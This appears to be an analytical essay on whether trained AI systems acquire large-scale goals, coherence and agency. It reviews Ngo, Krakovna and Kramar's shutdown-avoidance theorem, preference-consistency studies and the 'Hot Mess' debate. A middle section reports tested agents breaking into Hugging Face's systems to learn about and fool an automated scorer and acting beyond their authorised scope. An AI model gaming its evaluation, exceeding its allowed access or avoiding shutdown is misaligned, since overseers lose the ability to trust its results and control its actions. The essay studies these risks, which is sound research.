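Ngo doubted that utility functions over states of the world usefully describe a trained system's goals. He proposed that an agent formulates its goals in terms of whatever concepts it has. Some of these concepts refer to outcomes, such as a parcel being in a bin, and others refer to rules or to the agent's own thinking. People who want to be cooperative or moral, for instance, often think about what kinds of action to take or how to reach a decision, not just about results. People cannot fully inspect their own concepts, so some concepts that shape their goals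 may be unconscious.

On this account, a goal generalises in the same way as the concepts that make it up. If the robot's concept of a parcel covers boxes of every size, its goal will extend to a crate unlike any it saw in training. But if its goal is to deliver parcels with its own arm, a second machine won't help it achieve that goal, however far ahead it plans.

Ngo suggested several ways a small goal might become a large one. An agent trained in a simulation might transfer its attitudes to the corresponding things in the much larger real world. He compared this to a person who learns that their whole life has been a simulation and steps out into a similar world, where they would probably still want good food and fulfilling relationships. An agent that always earned reward by accumulating resources might learn the goal of amassing as many as possible, which has no upper limit. Agents trained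 by competing in a small arena might still try to outdo each other when operating on a very large scale.

A commenter asked whether such goals were really utility functions that treat some outcomes as equivalent. Ngo liked the idea of equivalent outcomes, but his definition also included goals about rules, which are harder to describe that way. He thought that talk of utility functions gives "an illusion of mathematical transparency". But to make predictions with his own account, one has to work out which concepts a system will have, how they will extend to new cases and how the system will reason with them. Ngo acknowledged that this appears intractable.

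### The Riemann hypothesis and ten cups of coffee

One reader thought Ngo had overlooked the point of Bostrom's examples. In one of them, an AI whose final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis turns the Solar System into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. The reader asked whether Ngo considered the argument behind it invalid, since it seems to show that even a modest goal gives a system reasons to seek influence.

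Ngo said yes, because the argument leaves out what it means to "give an AI a goal". Suppose engineers reward an AI each time it solves a maths problem, and in training it can only think, not seize resources. The AI may learn the goal of solving such problems by "any means possible", or the goal of solving them only by thinking. Both goals are consistent with its training, but Ngo would call only the first one large-scale.

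He conceded that "large-scale" might be a bad term, because the difference also lies in how the agent thinks about its goal. If he wants to put a cup on a table, he has a particular cup, a particular table and certain kinds of action in mind. If it turned out that he had to bring about world peace first, he would just give up. He attributed this to how concepts work rather than to having safe values, because people notice when the context has changed drastically. He described a large-scale goal as having a mental tag, "ignore context". Some people have such goals, but he thought goals with reasonable boundaries were more natural for tasks such as solving a specific maths problem or managing a specific factory.

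The cup is not the best test of this idea, because world peace is very difficult and a person holding a cup has other things to do, so they would have good reason to give up even if their goal did ignore context. Ngo's other example avoids this problem. In it, a customer could raise the chance of getting a coffee by 1 per cent by ordering ten coffees instead of one. The customer might decide against it to save money, but even one who didn't care about the money might never consider it, because their goal is to get a coffee and not to "ensure that I have coffee with maximum probability". Ngo said that some people are like this with all their goals, and asked why an AI couldn't be too.

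Bostrom describes an agent with a modest goal, to have exactly 32 paperclips. It keeps checking its paperclips because he specified that it maximises the probability of having them. If Ngo is right, a trained system could have a modest goal without maximising the probability of achieving it.

One of the reader's two further doubts was that influence-seeking might emerge without any training in it, just as humans learned to launch rockets although evolution never selected them for it. Ngo did not rule this out. He claimed only that training always happens in some context, so nobody can assume the resulting goal is free of context.

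The reader also objected that an AI needs common sense to stay within reasonable boundaries, and that assuming it has common sense almost amounts to assuming it already does what people intend. Ngo replied that it may be very hard to train an AI without some common sense. An AI that learns to follow instructions, for example, has to understand what people mean by them. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to understand the context of their tasks, but a system can understand the limits its users had in mind and still not keep to them.

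The commenter who compared Systems A and B would say that a system that ignores context differs in its agency rather than its goals, and Ngo's concession about how an agent thinks partly supports this view. The disagreement matters more as systems improve, because better planning may remove limits that come only from considering few plans, but it gives a system no reason to cross limits that are part of its goal.

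### Whether small goals grow

Ngo expected AI systems to be trained on tasks smaller or shorter than some of those people want done in the real world, so he did not think training would directly select for very large or long-term goals. He still thought the systems' goals would probably generalise to larger scales, and his main evidence was human ambition. Our ancestors evolved in fairly small surroundings, and evolution never significantly favoured people who cared about events on the other side of the world or several centuries ahead. Yet many people now devote their lives to influencing the whole world through science, business or politics, and some hope their influence will last for millennia.

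Ngo also expected researchers to encourage such generalisation. An AI that runs a company needs both the ability and the motivation to choose between actions based on their worldwide consequences over years or decades. A system can have one without the other. Ngo told Filan that he expected AI systems to do well at tasks lasting minutes or hours before they could manage research projects lasting six months or a year. But a system that can work on a project for a year need not have goals that extend beyond the end of the project.

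The human example shows that selection on a small scale can produce goals on a very large scale, but it is weaker evidence of how often this will happen. Many people have no worldwide ambitions, and those with such ambitions have usually learned from others to think about distant places and times. Ngo's argument about context also counts against his own expectation, and in the comments he said he was quite uncertain which kind of goal current training methods would produce by default.

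In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) approached the question mathematically by defining the training-compatible goal set, which contains every goal for which a system's behaviour in training was the best possible. One of their examples is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both belong to the set. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end.

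They then imagined an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or do something else. If shutting down is best under a goal in the set, that goal can be altered by swapping the value it gives to shutdown with the value it gives to another unfamiliar state, one the agent can return to repeatedly. The swap doesn't affect anything that happened in training, so the altered goal is also in the set. Under the altered goal, the agent does better by staying on, because it can collect the higher value many times. If the swap works for nine such states, at least nine times as many goals in the set favour staying on as favour shutting down.

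The result depends on how far ahead the agent looks, which the discount factor γ measures. Take a state that the agent reaches on its third step and then never leaves. If shutting down on the first step counts as 1, all the agent's time in this state counts as

γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ²/(1 − γ)

For γ = 0.5 this is 0.5, which is less than the single shutdown, so the swap may not work. For γ = 0.9 it is 8.1, and the swap always works. An agent that gives more weight to the future therefore avoids shutdown under a larger share of the possible goals.

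Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the set, and that the agent can no longer reach any state it visited in training. Their swaps treat the values of unfamiliar states as independent of the values of familiar ones. But if Ngo is right, the agent's concepts connect the two, so an agent that learned to solve problems by thinking may apply the same limit in a new place. The theorem shows what to expect if training leaves a new situation completely open, but Ngo's examples suggest that training often won't.

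### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

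Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a program by using one specified weakness. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail. The specified weakness could not work for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) reported that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn more about an automated scorer so that they could fool it. She had expected them to be stealing answers, but they had found another way to work out the answers within hours. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its answer. The table gives the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour; an agent could have several.

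| Apparent reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

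These numbers are rough. An AI model sorted the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work in detail.

Unlike the person with the cup, the agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. OpenAI named this as a key driver of the incident, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026) in *OpenAI has published a technical report on the Hugging Face hack*. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, 198 of the 989 tasks had not been solved by any model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board.

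The agents also understood what OpenAI wanted. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did, though there were a few exceptions. One agent declined to take part in the attack. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a restricted dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. The agents did follow some rules about how to act, but those rules excluded very few actions.

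The incident is also relevant to the dispute about Systems A and B. When one agent posted a way into Hugging Face, the others learned of a more powerful plan than their own. Of 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours, over 90 per cent soon joined in. So most of them had stayed away from Hugging Face because they knew of no way in or no use for it, not because their goals excluded such methods.

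The incident therefore supports the "any means possible" reading of what these agents had learned much more than it supports the idea that they had worldwide ambitions. Nearly all their stated reasons concerned getting a pass from the scorer. One of the main coordinators apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when the search turned up nothing that would help with this, though the record of its activity ends soon afterwards. A commenter on Cotra's essay suggested that the system was simply "trying very hard to complete the task", which is a fair description and shows that a goal can have a narrow aim but allow almost any means. Ngo's term "large-scale" covers both breadth of aims and breadth of means. Power was useful to these agents because they could gain it within days, while their tests were still running.

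The agents considered some results beyond their own tasks. Several risked failing their tests to run experiments whose results only the others would see. One wrote that it would no longer be running when the evidence arrived, but that helping would be altruistic. But another agent called off a similar experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed a small benefit to the group. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra said that typical cheating a year earlier had taken minutes and involved a single agent. These projects ran for about five days, and she thought the agents were willing to start some that might take weeks.

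Cotra also noted that the agents often gathered access and abilities without a clear idea of how these would help, which she saw as instrumental convergence. Some of this may have been habit, because by her account of OpenAI's findings, earlier training had rewarded some attempts to break out of the test environment. An agent with such a habit might collect access whether or not it expected any benefit.

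This training history also makes the incident an imperfect test of Ngo's maths example, in which the AI can only think. OpenAI's agents had cheated successfully in training, so a goal that left out the rules fitted their experience better than one that included them. But as Cotra pointed out, training cannot have rewarded the whole plan, because the agents never attacked Hugging Face in training. They applied what they had learned from smaller violations to a much larger one, which is the kind of generalisation that worried Ngo.

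Patel was puzzled that the agents cared about the test, since a test, unlike training, doesn't change a model's weights. Cotra replied that an AI that made an effort only in training would be useless, and its developers would try again until they had one that also made an effort elsewhere. Developers therefore have a strong reason to produce goals that carry over from training to other settings. They also want the limits on a task to carry over, but in this case most of the limits did not.

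One incident cannot show how common such goals are. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the investigators studied those that used the message board, so the figure of over 90 per cent applies to agents that had already broken one rule. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. All or nearly all had started on cybersecurity tasks. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and said they could not rule out that it had misled them.

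They did not examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the question of whether such an AI would resist being switched off if the shutdown would prevent it from getting a good score. The records do not show whether these agents would have resisted, because a large share of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably when an outside process ended their runs without warning.

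## Coherence within one system, across contexts and in groups

Almost all the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model, and they pooled their findings even though each had its own test to pass. Whether to treat such a group as one agent or as hundreds depends on how well its members' efforts fit together. Ngo called this coherence and applied the term to single systems as well as groups. Other writers use the word for different properties, so readers can easily mistake evidence for one property for evidence of another.

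A system might have preferences that no trader can exploit with a money pump. All its parts might work towards one plan. It might keep the same goal over time, or it might show the same goal in different contexts, such as when it answers a questionnaire and when it does a job. Each of these can occur without at least one of the others:

| Kind of coherence | An example that has it | What the example lacks |
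|---|---|---|
| preferences nobody can exploit | the twitching robot | any plan to unite behind |
| unity behind one plan | a crew that obeys every order of a captain who prefers Lisbon to Cadiz, Cadiz to Genoa and Genoa to Lisbon | unexploitable preferences, since a port agent can charge for each change of course |
| a lasting goal | a smoker who has wanted to quit for ten years and still lights up | unity |
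| the same goal in different contexts | an office program that saves money in all its tasks until an update, and afterwards saves time in all of them | a lasting goal |

### One plan, and for how long

Ngo wrote that people lack coherence when they have inner conflicts, for example between fast, automatic thinking (system 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (system 2). Someone who has decided to finish a tax return but keeps picking up her phone has this kind of conflict. People also lack coherence when their goals change a lot over time. A student who moves from medicine to law and then to music may work hard at each without qualifying in any of them. Ngo thought human inner conflict might be just a by-product of evolution, but he didn't rule out that a single AGI could develop separate modules and have comparable problems.

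The student is perfectly united at any moment, so this case is about how long a goal lasts. The commenter who questioned whether an agent must keep one goal forever still considered an agent that does so very dangerous. Ngo agreed that the goal need not last forever, but said that an agent must keep it for "more than a few minutes" and that the whole system must work towards it. The commenter accepted this, on the understanding that coherence means having the same goal for long enough.

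How long a goal must last depends on the plan. Taking over a second machine helps the warehouse robot achieve its goal only after six hours. If the robot's goal changes every hour, it will have a different goal by then. The goal also need not be stored in the system's weights. A language model that keeps rereading its instructions can stay on one task as long as they remain in its context.

### Groups as agents

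Ngo found it most natural to think about coherence in groups, whose members can have more or less similar goals and coordinate more or less well. He saw no reason why one neural network must contain all six abilities. For instance, one member of a group might make plans while another carries them out.

Whether a group acts as a single goal-directed agent depends heavily on how its members learned to interact. If engineers train them mainly to cooperate, the group is more likely to be such an agent, even if no member is very agentic on its own. But Ngo saw good reasons to expect some competition in training, which would undermine the group's unity. Competition is a doubtful safety measure, though, because each member may learn to seek influence in order to beat the others, so a divided group could contain more short-term power-seeking than a united one.

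A group can also become powerful without being united, as humanity did with no common plan. Low coherence makes a group worse at carrying out a joint plan, but its members can still change the world drastically.

The AIs in a group may also have had no joint training. Any cooperation would then depend on how well they generalise from other skills. People find this hard to imagine because human brains are so well adapted to group life. Ngo pointed out that if people and well-behaved AIs hold most of the power, AIs with conflicting goals have a reason to work together. They could build trust in some ways that people can't, such as sending a potential ally a copy of themselves to inspect, but they couldn't prove their sincerity by risking their own bodies, as people can.

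Ngo compared groups of copies with groups of specialists. Copies should understand each other well and largely share their goals, so one might predict how goal-directed the group will be by studying the original. A group of specialists could be much more agentic than any of its members, so it might be easier to use some members safely without the rest. For example, a company could use the member that analyses data and leave out the one that makes long-term plans. This precaution fails if a user supplies the missing part, as when the mediocre trading program consults a superintelligent question-answering system.

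Competition makes a group harder to predict, as with the two mice that Rajcic and Søgaard imagined, but even a cooperative group of consistent members can have inconsistent preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. The Marquis de Condorcet later gave it a formal statement. Suppose three robots vote on how to spend the next hour:

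| Robot | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | sorting | cleaning | charging |
| B | cleaning | charging | sorting |
| C | charging | sorting | cleaning |

When three robots vote on what to do as a group, sorting beats cleaning by two votes to one, cleaning beats charging, and charging beats sorting. A trader could run a money pump on the group but not on any single robot. The same could happen inside one system if several sets of preferences influence its choices.

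### How consistent language models' choices are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have preferences that a single utility function can describe. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program selected the most informative ones.

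They fitted a statistical model to the answers in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), because a language model doesn't always give the same answer. The probability that it prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. With no gap it gives 0.5, and with a gap as large as the combined spread it gives 0.84.

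This description fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with a quarter for random answers. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

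The results here mainly concern consistent preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stay the same across contexts. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the wording and the labels, added typing errors, and placed questions after long software logs. The rankings remained very similar. This is good evidence that the preferences don't depend on how the questions are presented, although the model was answering a questionnaire in every version.

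One of Mazeika and colleagues' findings is a reason to doubt that the preferences would last. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and another sum after 1 to 60 months, and found that GPT-4o's answers closely fit a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. Suppose a sum loses value according to 1/(1 + 0.2n) after n months. Then $1,150 in a month is worth about $958 now, so an agent takes $1,000 today. If both payments are a year further off, the $1,150 is worth about $319 and the $1,000 about $294, so the agent plans to wait for the larger payment, but changes its mind once the year is over. Mazeika and colleagues did not test whether a model does this. They did find that larger models were more averse to outcomes in which their preferences had changed, though a stated wish to keep one's values doesn't guarantee that one will.

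The averages hide the effect of the order in which the outcomes are listed. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it often picks "A" whichever outcome comes first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks "B". Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference. Doing so improves the fit considerably, which supports their interpretation, but a user who asks only once may still get an answer that depends on the order.

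### One ranking or several

Chawla and colleagues argue that inconsistent answers often come from several consistent rankings within one model, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". They mean this only as a description of behaviour, not of mechanism. If a model answered each question with the ranking of one of the three robots, chosen at random, it would prefer sorting to cleaning, cleaning to charging, and charging to sorting, each two thirds of the time. No single ranking with random errors would produce that pattern in the long run.

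Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: judging which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. They tested whether the models' choices followed a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model prefers x to y with probability 0.7 and y to z with probability 0.8, it should prefer x to z with probability at least 0.8. Violations were too frequent for chance to explain, even when the wording and order of the questions were fixed. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for instance, preferred to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

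This is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than it seems, because the rule assumes equally large random errors for every item, while their model gives each outcome its own spread. An agent might nearly always choose a fresh apple over a bruised one, but choose it over a mystery box only 58 per cent of the time because the box's appeal varies so much. These choices break the rule, but a single ranking with unequal spreads explains them. Only real cycles, such as the one with the athlete, count against such a ranking.

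Chawla and colleagues also fitted a model with several rankings, which often predicted new answers better than a model with one. They report an effective number of rankings, which is 2 if two rankings are equally common and about 1.4 if one accounts for 90 per cent of the answers:

| Respondent | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
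| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49 (poor fit) | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

OLMo's result for cities shows that several rankings need not mean several sets of values. City populations have right answers, so OLMo's rankings of them are probably different ways of guessing. Chawla and colleagues also found, in trials with artificial data, that their method becomes less reliable at five rankings, which is close to the number found for OLMo on cities.

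In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found inconsistency in a related task, in which a model estimates what a person wants. If the model says someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $50 for a chair, it should also say this person would pay $20 to exchange the lamp for the chair. They concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises such answers. These answers are estimates of the person's preferences, so their inconsistency doesn't show that the model's own preferences are inconsistent.

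### Preferences that don't affect the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences a model reveals in a questionnaire also influence its behaviour in other settings. They first repeated the method of Mazeika and colleagues with seven models and four kinds of outcome: government policies, and saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species. They fitted one ranking for each model and kind of outcome, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting.

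The researchers then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the two texts without knowing which was which. Across 8,400 pairs, excluding ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

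The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added an appeal to make a strong effort, that version won 76.8 per cent of the time. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2 per cent. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse than offering nothing, with a win rate of 40.5 per cent, so outcomes could affect the quality of the work in at least some cases.

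Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the same goal shows in different contexts, and mostly it did not. Mazeika and colleagues' finding about consistent choices still stands, but this result makes it much less alarming. One innocent explanation is that the models resemble a conscientious translator, who does equally good work for a client whose cause she dislikes. She might still choose a client whose cause she prefers if she could take only one, but Zhou and Ackerman did not give the models that choice. Their result therefore rules out one way for a preference to guide behaviour and leaves others open.

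Mazeika and colleagues had noticed a related mismatch in GPT-4o. Its choices imply that it values some nationalities' lives above others, but it may deny this when asked directly.

### Errors that change from run to run

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether a model that fails a task repeatedly fails in the same way each time. They took consistent failure as a sign that a model is pursuing a wrong goal, and inconsistent failure as a sign that it is a "hot mess". They divided the average error into bias, which measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance, which measures how much its results differ from each other:

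error = bias² + variance

Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. For coding tasks they recorded which automatic tests a model's program passed in each of 30 runs, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Applied to a single test, the formula gives:

| Runs passed, out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
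| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. Besides coding, the tasks included science questions, general knowledge and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but almost the same accuracy.

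*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this comparison. A long chain of plausible reasoning can probably justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which would be a fact about the questions rather than the models. The objection is reasonable, so the experiment doesn't show that longer thinking causes less consistent answers. The correlation still matters to anyone who has to rely on a model for long tasks.

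The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions consistency stayed about the same or fell. Averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers. Averaging nine would reduce the variance in the last row of the table from 0.09 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 90 to 50 per cent. But as Hägele and colleagues noted, an AI acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

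Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concluded that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's definition of incoherence doesn't support this conclusion. By this measure, a rock is perfectly coherent, like the model in the first row of the table, and a nearly perfect system whose few errors are random is very incoherent. He did not find the prospect of a superintelligence of the second kind reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that such a system would put people in a much better position, and that he trusts simple measurements of trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence.

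RobertM is right about the definition. For a single coding test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so it rises as a model improves. The paper's team conceded in a reply that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used the term "incoherence". The team also said they hadn't studied whether a model's errors within a single run are consistent with each other. This matters because an agent could adopt a different wrong goal in each run and pursue it single-mindedly for days. It would score high on error-incoherence even though it kept its goal throughout each run.

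The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the tasks did not reward the wrong thing. They expect that if the training objective is faulty, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

Error-consistency is closest to having the same goal in different contexts, with each repeated run counted as a new context, but it measures results rather than goals. A model can therefore make inconsistent errors and still have the consistent preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found, just as a chess player can want to win every game and lose each one through a different blunder. Mazeika and colleagues do disagree with Chawla and colleagues about whether one ranking is enough to describe a model's choices. Their studies used different questions and mostly different models, so the answer may depend on both.

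None of these studies directly measures unity behind one plan. A commenter on RobertM's essay distinguished "absolute coherence", the ability to put many things together, from "relative coherence", how well a system uses its parts compared with what small rearrangements could achieve. The commenter thought Google is less coherent in the relative sense now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though far more capable.

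## Whether intelligence alone produces agency

If Google has become more capable but less coherent, then capability can increase while at least one component of agency decreases. Some people in AI safety expect capability and agency to rise together in AI systems, whatever the designers intend. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2019) named this idea in *Let's talk about “Convergent Rationality”*. In a comment, he described the thesis roughly as the claim that unlimited growth in an AI system's capabilities drives unlimited growth in how rational, or "agenty", it is. He wanted to clarify the thesis more than to defend it, and he suspected that its strong form was wrong.

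### A classifier that could change its own test

Krueger's example is a system that learns to label data as accurately as possible. If it labels photographs of cats and dogs, and 4 per cent are too blurred for anyone to do better than guess, the best possible classifier scores about 98 per cent. It would score 100 per cent if all the test photographs were of cats, so a consequentialist that valued its own accuracy would replace the photographs if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary supervised learners don't do this even when they have the opportunity. According to the strong form of the thesis, they would start to, given enough capacity and pressure from training.

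Krueger's main reason for doubt was that rationality looks more or less like a design choice. Engineers can build a system that ignores the future, or give it a flawed model of its surroundings. He also compared self-improvement to counting. One can keep adding 1 forever without reaching infinity, and an agent that keeps improving itself may likewise never cross certain limits. But a system may get around a limit that its designers thought was fixed. OpenAI once trained a simulated robot whose control policy had no memory, and its researchers believed the policy sometimes stored information in the position of the robot's arms.

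A commenter offered an argument from self-modification. In the commenter's example, an agent is perfectly rational except that its makers have hard-coded the belief that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). If this agent builds a successor, it will see no need to hard-code the belief again, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. The successor therefore won't have the error. The argument works only because the agent is already almost fully rational and wants a competent successor. The commenter admitted that it might not apply to less orderly agents, such as people. Like Grace's argument about inconsistency, it doesn't explain how a system without goals would acquire any.

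Krueger separated his thesis from the claim that people will deliberately build agents, though he considered deliberate building the larger source of risk. In a draft summary posted in the comments on Krueger's post, Shah broadly agreed that capable AI systems will be goal-directed, because people have goals and will use AI to achieve them. Because Krueger had excluded that reason, Shah was not sure what the thesis claimed, and he suspected that it was false.

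Krueger thought the best remaining argument, which he considered broadly correct, concerned mesa-optimisers. According to this argument, the simplest solution to a complex enough task may be a system that contains an agent-like process and uses it to solve the task. Shah replied that this holds for the tasks people set. If so, the argument is about intelligence together with a certain kind of training, which is close to Ngo's position.

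Another commenter questioned how sure anyone could be that the thesis is false, and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of its being true would have most of the same practical consequences as certainty. A safety plan that relies on the thesis being false therefore needs strong evidence. This is sensible advice for someone planning to deploy a supposedly goalless superintelligence, but it gives no reason to think the thesis is likely.

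### Agency as something training has to select for

Ngo's report of 2020 takes the opposite view to the thesis. One can set out his argument in three premises:

1. Agency is a set of specific abilities, such as planning and self-awareness, which a system needs in addition to its other intellectual skills.
2. These abilities develop only if training selects for them, meaning that systems which have them do better in training.
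3. Training a system to answer questions, even very difficult ones, need not select for them.

A system could therefore become extremely intelligent without becoming much of an agent. The second premise contradicts convergent rationality. Ngo allowed that a system that was already very intelligent would acquire the six abilities more easily, so on his view intelligence makes selection for agency more effective but doesn't replace it.

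Ngo offered as supporting evidence Moravec's paradox, the observation that the skills people find hardest are often the easiest for AI, and the reverse. For example, computers beat the world chess champion long before robots could reliably fold a shirt. Ngo suggested that the ability to do scientific research might similarly be easier to build than goals and desires, which are much more deeply ingrained in people. He argued that understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to us because evolution selected our ancestors for acting on what they understood.

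Moravec's paradox is weak support. Its standard examples are perception and movement, and goal pursuit may not belong in the same category. A minimax program of a few dozen lines can pursue a win at noughts and crosses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept working on their projects for days, so training can evidently produce persistence. At most, the paradox shows that the order in which abilities evolved is a poor guide to the order in which AI will acquire them.

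Ngo's second piece of evidence was the human visual system, which does useful and sophisticated processing but isn't very goal-directed itself. This shows that complex cognition can exist without agency, but the visual system has a narrow job and leaves decisions to the rest of the brain. A system that answers questions about everything has to answer questions about planning, even if it never plans anything itself.

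Shah discussed a similar case. He considered AlphaGo goal-directed when it searched through future moves. He would not call its networks goal-directed without the search, even though they would still beat the person he was talking to. Orseau and colleagues had used the same kind of network as an example of a system that is easiest to understand as wanting to win. Whether AlphaGo's network shows skill without agency therefore depends on whether one judges agency by structure or by behaviour.

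The third support was the language models of the time, which could already answer a wide range of questions. Ngo could imagine further training of the same kind producing models that answered questions no human could but still had none of the six abilities. In 2020 this was a conjecture about future systems, and researchers have since been able to test parts of it.

Ngo also gave the case against his own conclusion. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to pursue their goals in an open-ended environment. If AI developers train agents in a similar way, for instance in a complex simulated world or through extended conversations, agents that consider the long-term effects of their actions will generally do better, and training will favour them. Competition strengthens this effect, because an agent benefits from planning further ahead than its rivals and from adapting when they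 interfere. Ngo was less sure about the overall effect of interaction among many agents, which in humans also produced altruism, some of it not consequentialist.

This counterargument doesn't challenge the second premise, because the environment does the selecting, but it does threaten the conclusion. If open-ended environments are the only practical way to reach very high intelligence, then an intelligent system without goals is possible in principle but can't be built in practice.

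### Animals and early reinforcement learning

Every generally intelligent creature we know of is fairly goal-directed, but Shah considered this weak evidence for convergent rationality in the third of his four essays. If only humans count as generally intelligent, the correlation rests on a sample of one. Counting other animals strengthens the evidence somewhat, because an octopus has a very different nervous system and evolutionary history from ours. But evolution produced all of them, by what Shah called a relatively stupid blind search over a large space. The evidence made him more wary of creating AI by that method, but not much more confident that all good AI systems must be goal-directed.

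Evolution selects animals for what they do, not for answering questions correctly, so Ngo would also expect every intelligent animal to be an agent. This is a further reason to discount the correlation between intelligence and agency in animals as evidence that intelligence alone produces agency.

Shah gave more weight to reinforcement learning, and guessed in 2019 that it was the most likely route to AI that surpasses people. In theory, a reinforcement learning agent should maximise reward for the rest of time, which is about as long-term as a goal can be. The agents of the day instead mostly repeated what had worked before, and typically failed in situations unlike those in training.

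Training was also divided into episodes, such as single games, so Shah expected agents to care at most about the current episode. A commenter suggested that an agent might still come to value later episodes. Shah replied that an agent that spent a whole episode earning money for the future would get no reward during that episode, so training would select against it.

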